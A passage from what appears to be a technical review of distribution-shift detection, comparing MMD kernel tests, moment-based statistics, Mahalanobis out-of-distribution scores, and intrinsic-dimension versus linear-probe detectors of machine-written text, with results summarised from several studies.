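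*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan et al., 2026) reproduced three of the tests and came within three to five percentage points of the original results on average. In two of its five families of artificial data streams, testing each coordinate separately missed every change in how the features related to the labels, while MMD detected them all. Separate tests would likewise miss a change in the correlation between two units. The participation ratio would usually reflect that change, but not if the correlation only switched sign, because the formula squares it.

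The researchers then added artificial drift to 137.5 million rows of data from the online shop Trendyol. Under strong drift, a fast approximation of MMD flagged 80% of the affected blocks of data and 3% of the unaffected ones. It flagged none of the affected blocks when the drift flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels. The statistics for all the tests jumped at one point before the drift began, which the researchers attribute to daytime traffic patterns. A sensitive test detects ordinary variation too, so the reference data should include the normal differences between hours and days.

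### How small a change can moments detect?

Kaleche tested several detectors on streams of text embeddings, cut into windows of 200 vectors. TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension were about 8, 7 and 9 for three embedding models with 384, 768 and 1,024 coordinates. For the smallest model, it took 160 principal components to capture 90% of the variance. Kaleche interprets the gap between the TwoNN estimate and the number of components as evidence of a curved manifold, but separate clusters, such as the 20 newsgroups that the texts came from, could also produce it.

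In one test, Kaleche made the texts in a window less varied, then transformed their vectors so that the mean and covariance matrix exactly matched the originals, so the total variance and the participation ratio could not change. Kaleche scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a changed window above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. MMD scored 0.60 with the median bandwidth and 1.00 with bandwidths of a quarter of the median or less. A fourth-moment statistic also scored 1.00 and took a twenty-fifth of the computing time.

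A moment is an average of a polynomial in the coordinates: the mean uses degree 1 and the covariance degree 2. Kaleche proved a limit on what such averages can guarantee. Scale the cloud to fit between −1 and 1 on every axis, and suppose that a share f of the points appears in a previously empty region of radius ε. To certify this from a single average, one needs a polynomial that is at least about 1/f times as large inside the region as outside it. A polynomial of degree N can achieve a contrast of at most about e^(2Nε), so the degree must satisfy

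N ≥ ln(1/f) / (2ε)

For 5% of the points in a region of radius 0.1, N must be at least 15. The participation ratio, the class spread and the FID are far below that because they use only means and covariances.

A small new cluster may shift the mean enough for a simple test to detect it, but this is not guaranteed. Reaching the minimum degree does not guarantee detection either. For example, the bound for the hole in the ring is about 3.8, but all moments up to the fourth match those of the disc. The law does not apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel, because that kernel is not a polynomial.

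The theory suggests an MMD bandwidth about as wide as the change, because Gaussian functions of that width were the most efficient probes in Kaleche's calculations. To test this, Kaleche replaced a small share of each window with a compact blob and searched for the bandwidth that detected it best. Over 26 runs, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to the blob's radius was 1.12, and half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52. The full range was 0.65 to 4.07, partly because some detection curves had a second peak at the size of the whole cloud.

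Nobody knows the size of a change in advance. Kaleche estimated it from the data, but the estimates were 1.6 to 3 times too large, so Kaleche halved them. The halved estimates gave an AUC of 0.95 in two settings. In one of them, the best AUC in the earlier search over bandwidths had been 0.83, so results vary between samples. Kernel tests with a suitable bandwidth were also more reliable than simpler statistics against changes designed to avoid detection.

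### Mahalanobis detection of unfamiliar inputs

All these tests need a batch of inputs. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes such window-level detection from sample-level detection, which scores each input separately. A common sample-level score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from a representation z to a class centre:

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

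The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation from a class centre along each eigenvector of the within-class covariance matrix Σ_W by the variance along that eigenvector, and sums the results. A deviation of 1 counts as 0.25 in a direction with variance 4 and as 100 in a direction with variance 0.01. A detector based on this distance flags inputs that are far from every class centre. Low-variance directions that hardly affect the participation ratio can therefore determine whether an input is flagged.

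*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tested this on image models, with ImageNet as the familiar data and five other collections as the unfamiliar data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the standard detector also accepted 25 to 46% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the model.

The performance of different versions of the detector correlated with different parts of the geometry. One version subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all classes together, and its performance correlated most strongly with within-class geometry. Another uses only that distribution, and its performance correlated mainly with the total covariance and the between-class matrix Σ_B. The standard detector was in between.

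The most consistent predictor of detection performance was the mean local dimension of the familiar images multiplied by how steeply the logarithms of their within-class eigenvalues decline. Models with a lower product generally detected unfamiliar images better. Janiak and colleagues used this product to choose how strongly to even out the lengths of each model's vectors. Within a single model, however, their rule usually selected the setting with the highest product, not the lowest. They acknowledge that a relationship found across models need not hold within one. Their rule reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 37.2% to 35.3%, while scaling every vector to length 1 reduced it to 36.0%. The geometry of familiar data can help explain why a detector works in one model and fails in another, but it is not yet a precise guide to tuning the detector.

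### Does machine-written text have a lower dimension?

In a well-known proposal, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), Tulchinskii and colleagues used dimension as a detector. They treated the token vectors of each text as a cloud of points and estimated its dimension d from the length of the shortest network connecting n of the points, which grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d). *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises their results as about 9 for human text in alphabetic languages, about 7 for Chinese, and roughly 1.5 less for machine-written text. The difference is hard to measure because doubling the number of points multiplies the network's length by 1.85 in 9 dimensions and by 1.82 in 7.5.

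Later studies found that the dimension of human text varies by more than this gap. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) reports dimensions of 6 to 7 for Hindi. Pedashenko and colleagues found averages of 7.5 to 8 for scientific writing and 9 to 10.5 for essays, informal posts and fiction, whereas Tulchinskii and colleagues had reported little difference between domains. A human-written abstract can therefore have a lower dimension than a machine-written story. Pedashenko and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between human and machine text is smaller for newer language models. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* adds that studies of such features almost never check how genre or the writer's preparation affects them.

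Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, confirmed the average difference but found it of little use for classifying individual texts. In Llama 3 8B, machine-written Wikipedia text had a lower local dimension and effective rank than human text. But when local dimension was used as a detector in 16 settings, its AUC ranged from only 0.47 to 0.77, averaging 0.57. If local dimension were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, that average would correspond to a difference between the group means of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

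Linear probes on the same model's activations scored 0.89 to 1.00. They needed labelled examples, but 10 to 100 were enough for them to perform well. A probe can use the position of a text's representation in latent space, which a dimension estimate ignores. Human and machine text were mostly on different sides of a flat boundary, so position distinguished them much better than dimension did.

### Detecting first, describing second

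The evidence favours using a two-sample test to decide whether a distribution has changed, and geometric measures to describe how. If the size of a possible change is unknown, MMD can combine several bandwidths. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* describes a version with ten. Once a test has found a difference, even geometric measures that haven't changed help describe it. For example, if the mean has shifted a lot but the spread, participation ratio and local dimension are stable, this suggests that the cloud moved without changing shape, as it might after a change in camera settings.

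Random splits can also show whether a difference in one of the measures is larger than expected by chance. One first subtracts each cloud's mean so that a shift does not add variance to the pooled cloud. One then compares the observed difference with the differences between randomly split groups. If many points come from the same video or document, the splits should keep them together, or the p-values will be too small.

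Neither geometric measures nor statistical tests establish whether a change harms a model. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then measured the original model's accuracy on the inputs that most clearly looked new. This still required correct labels, but only for a hundredth to a thousandth of the full sample.
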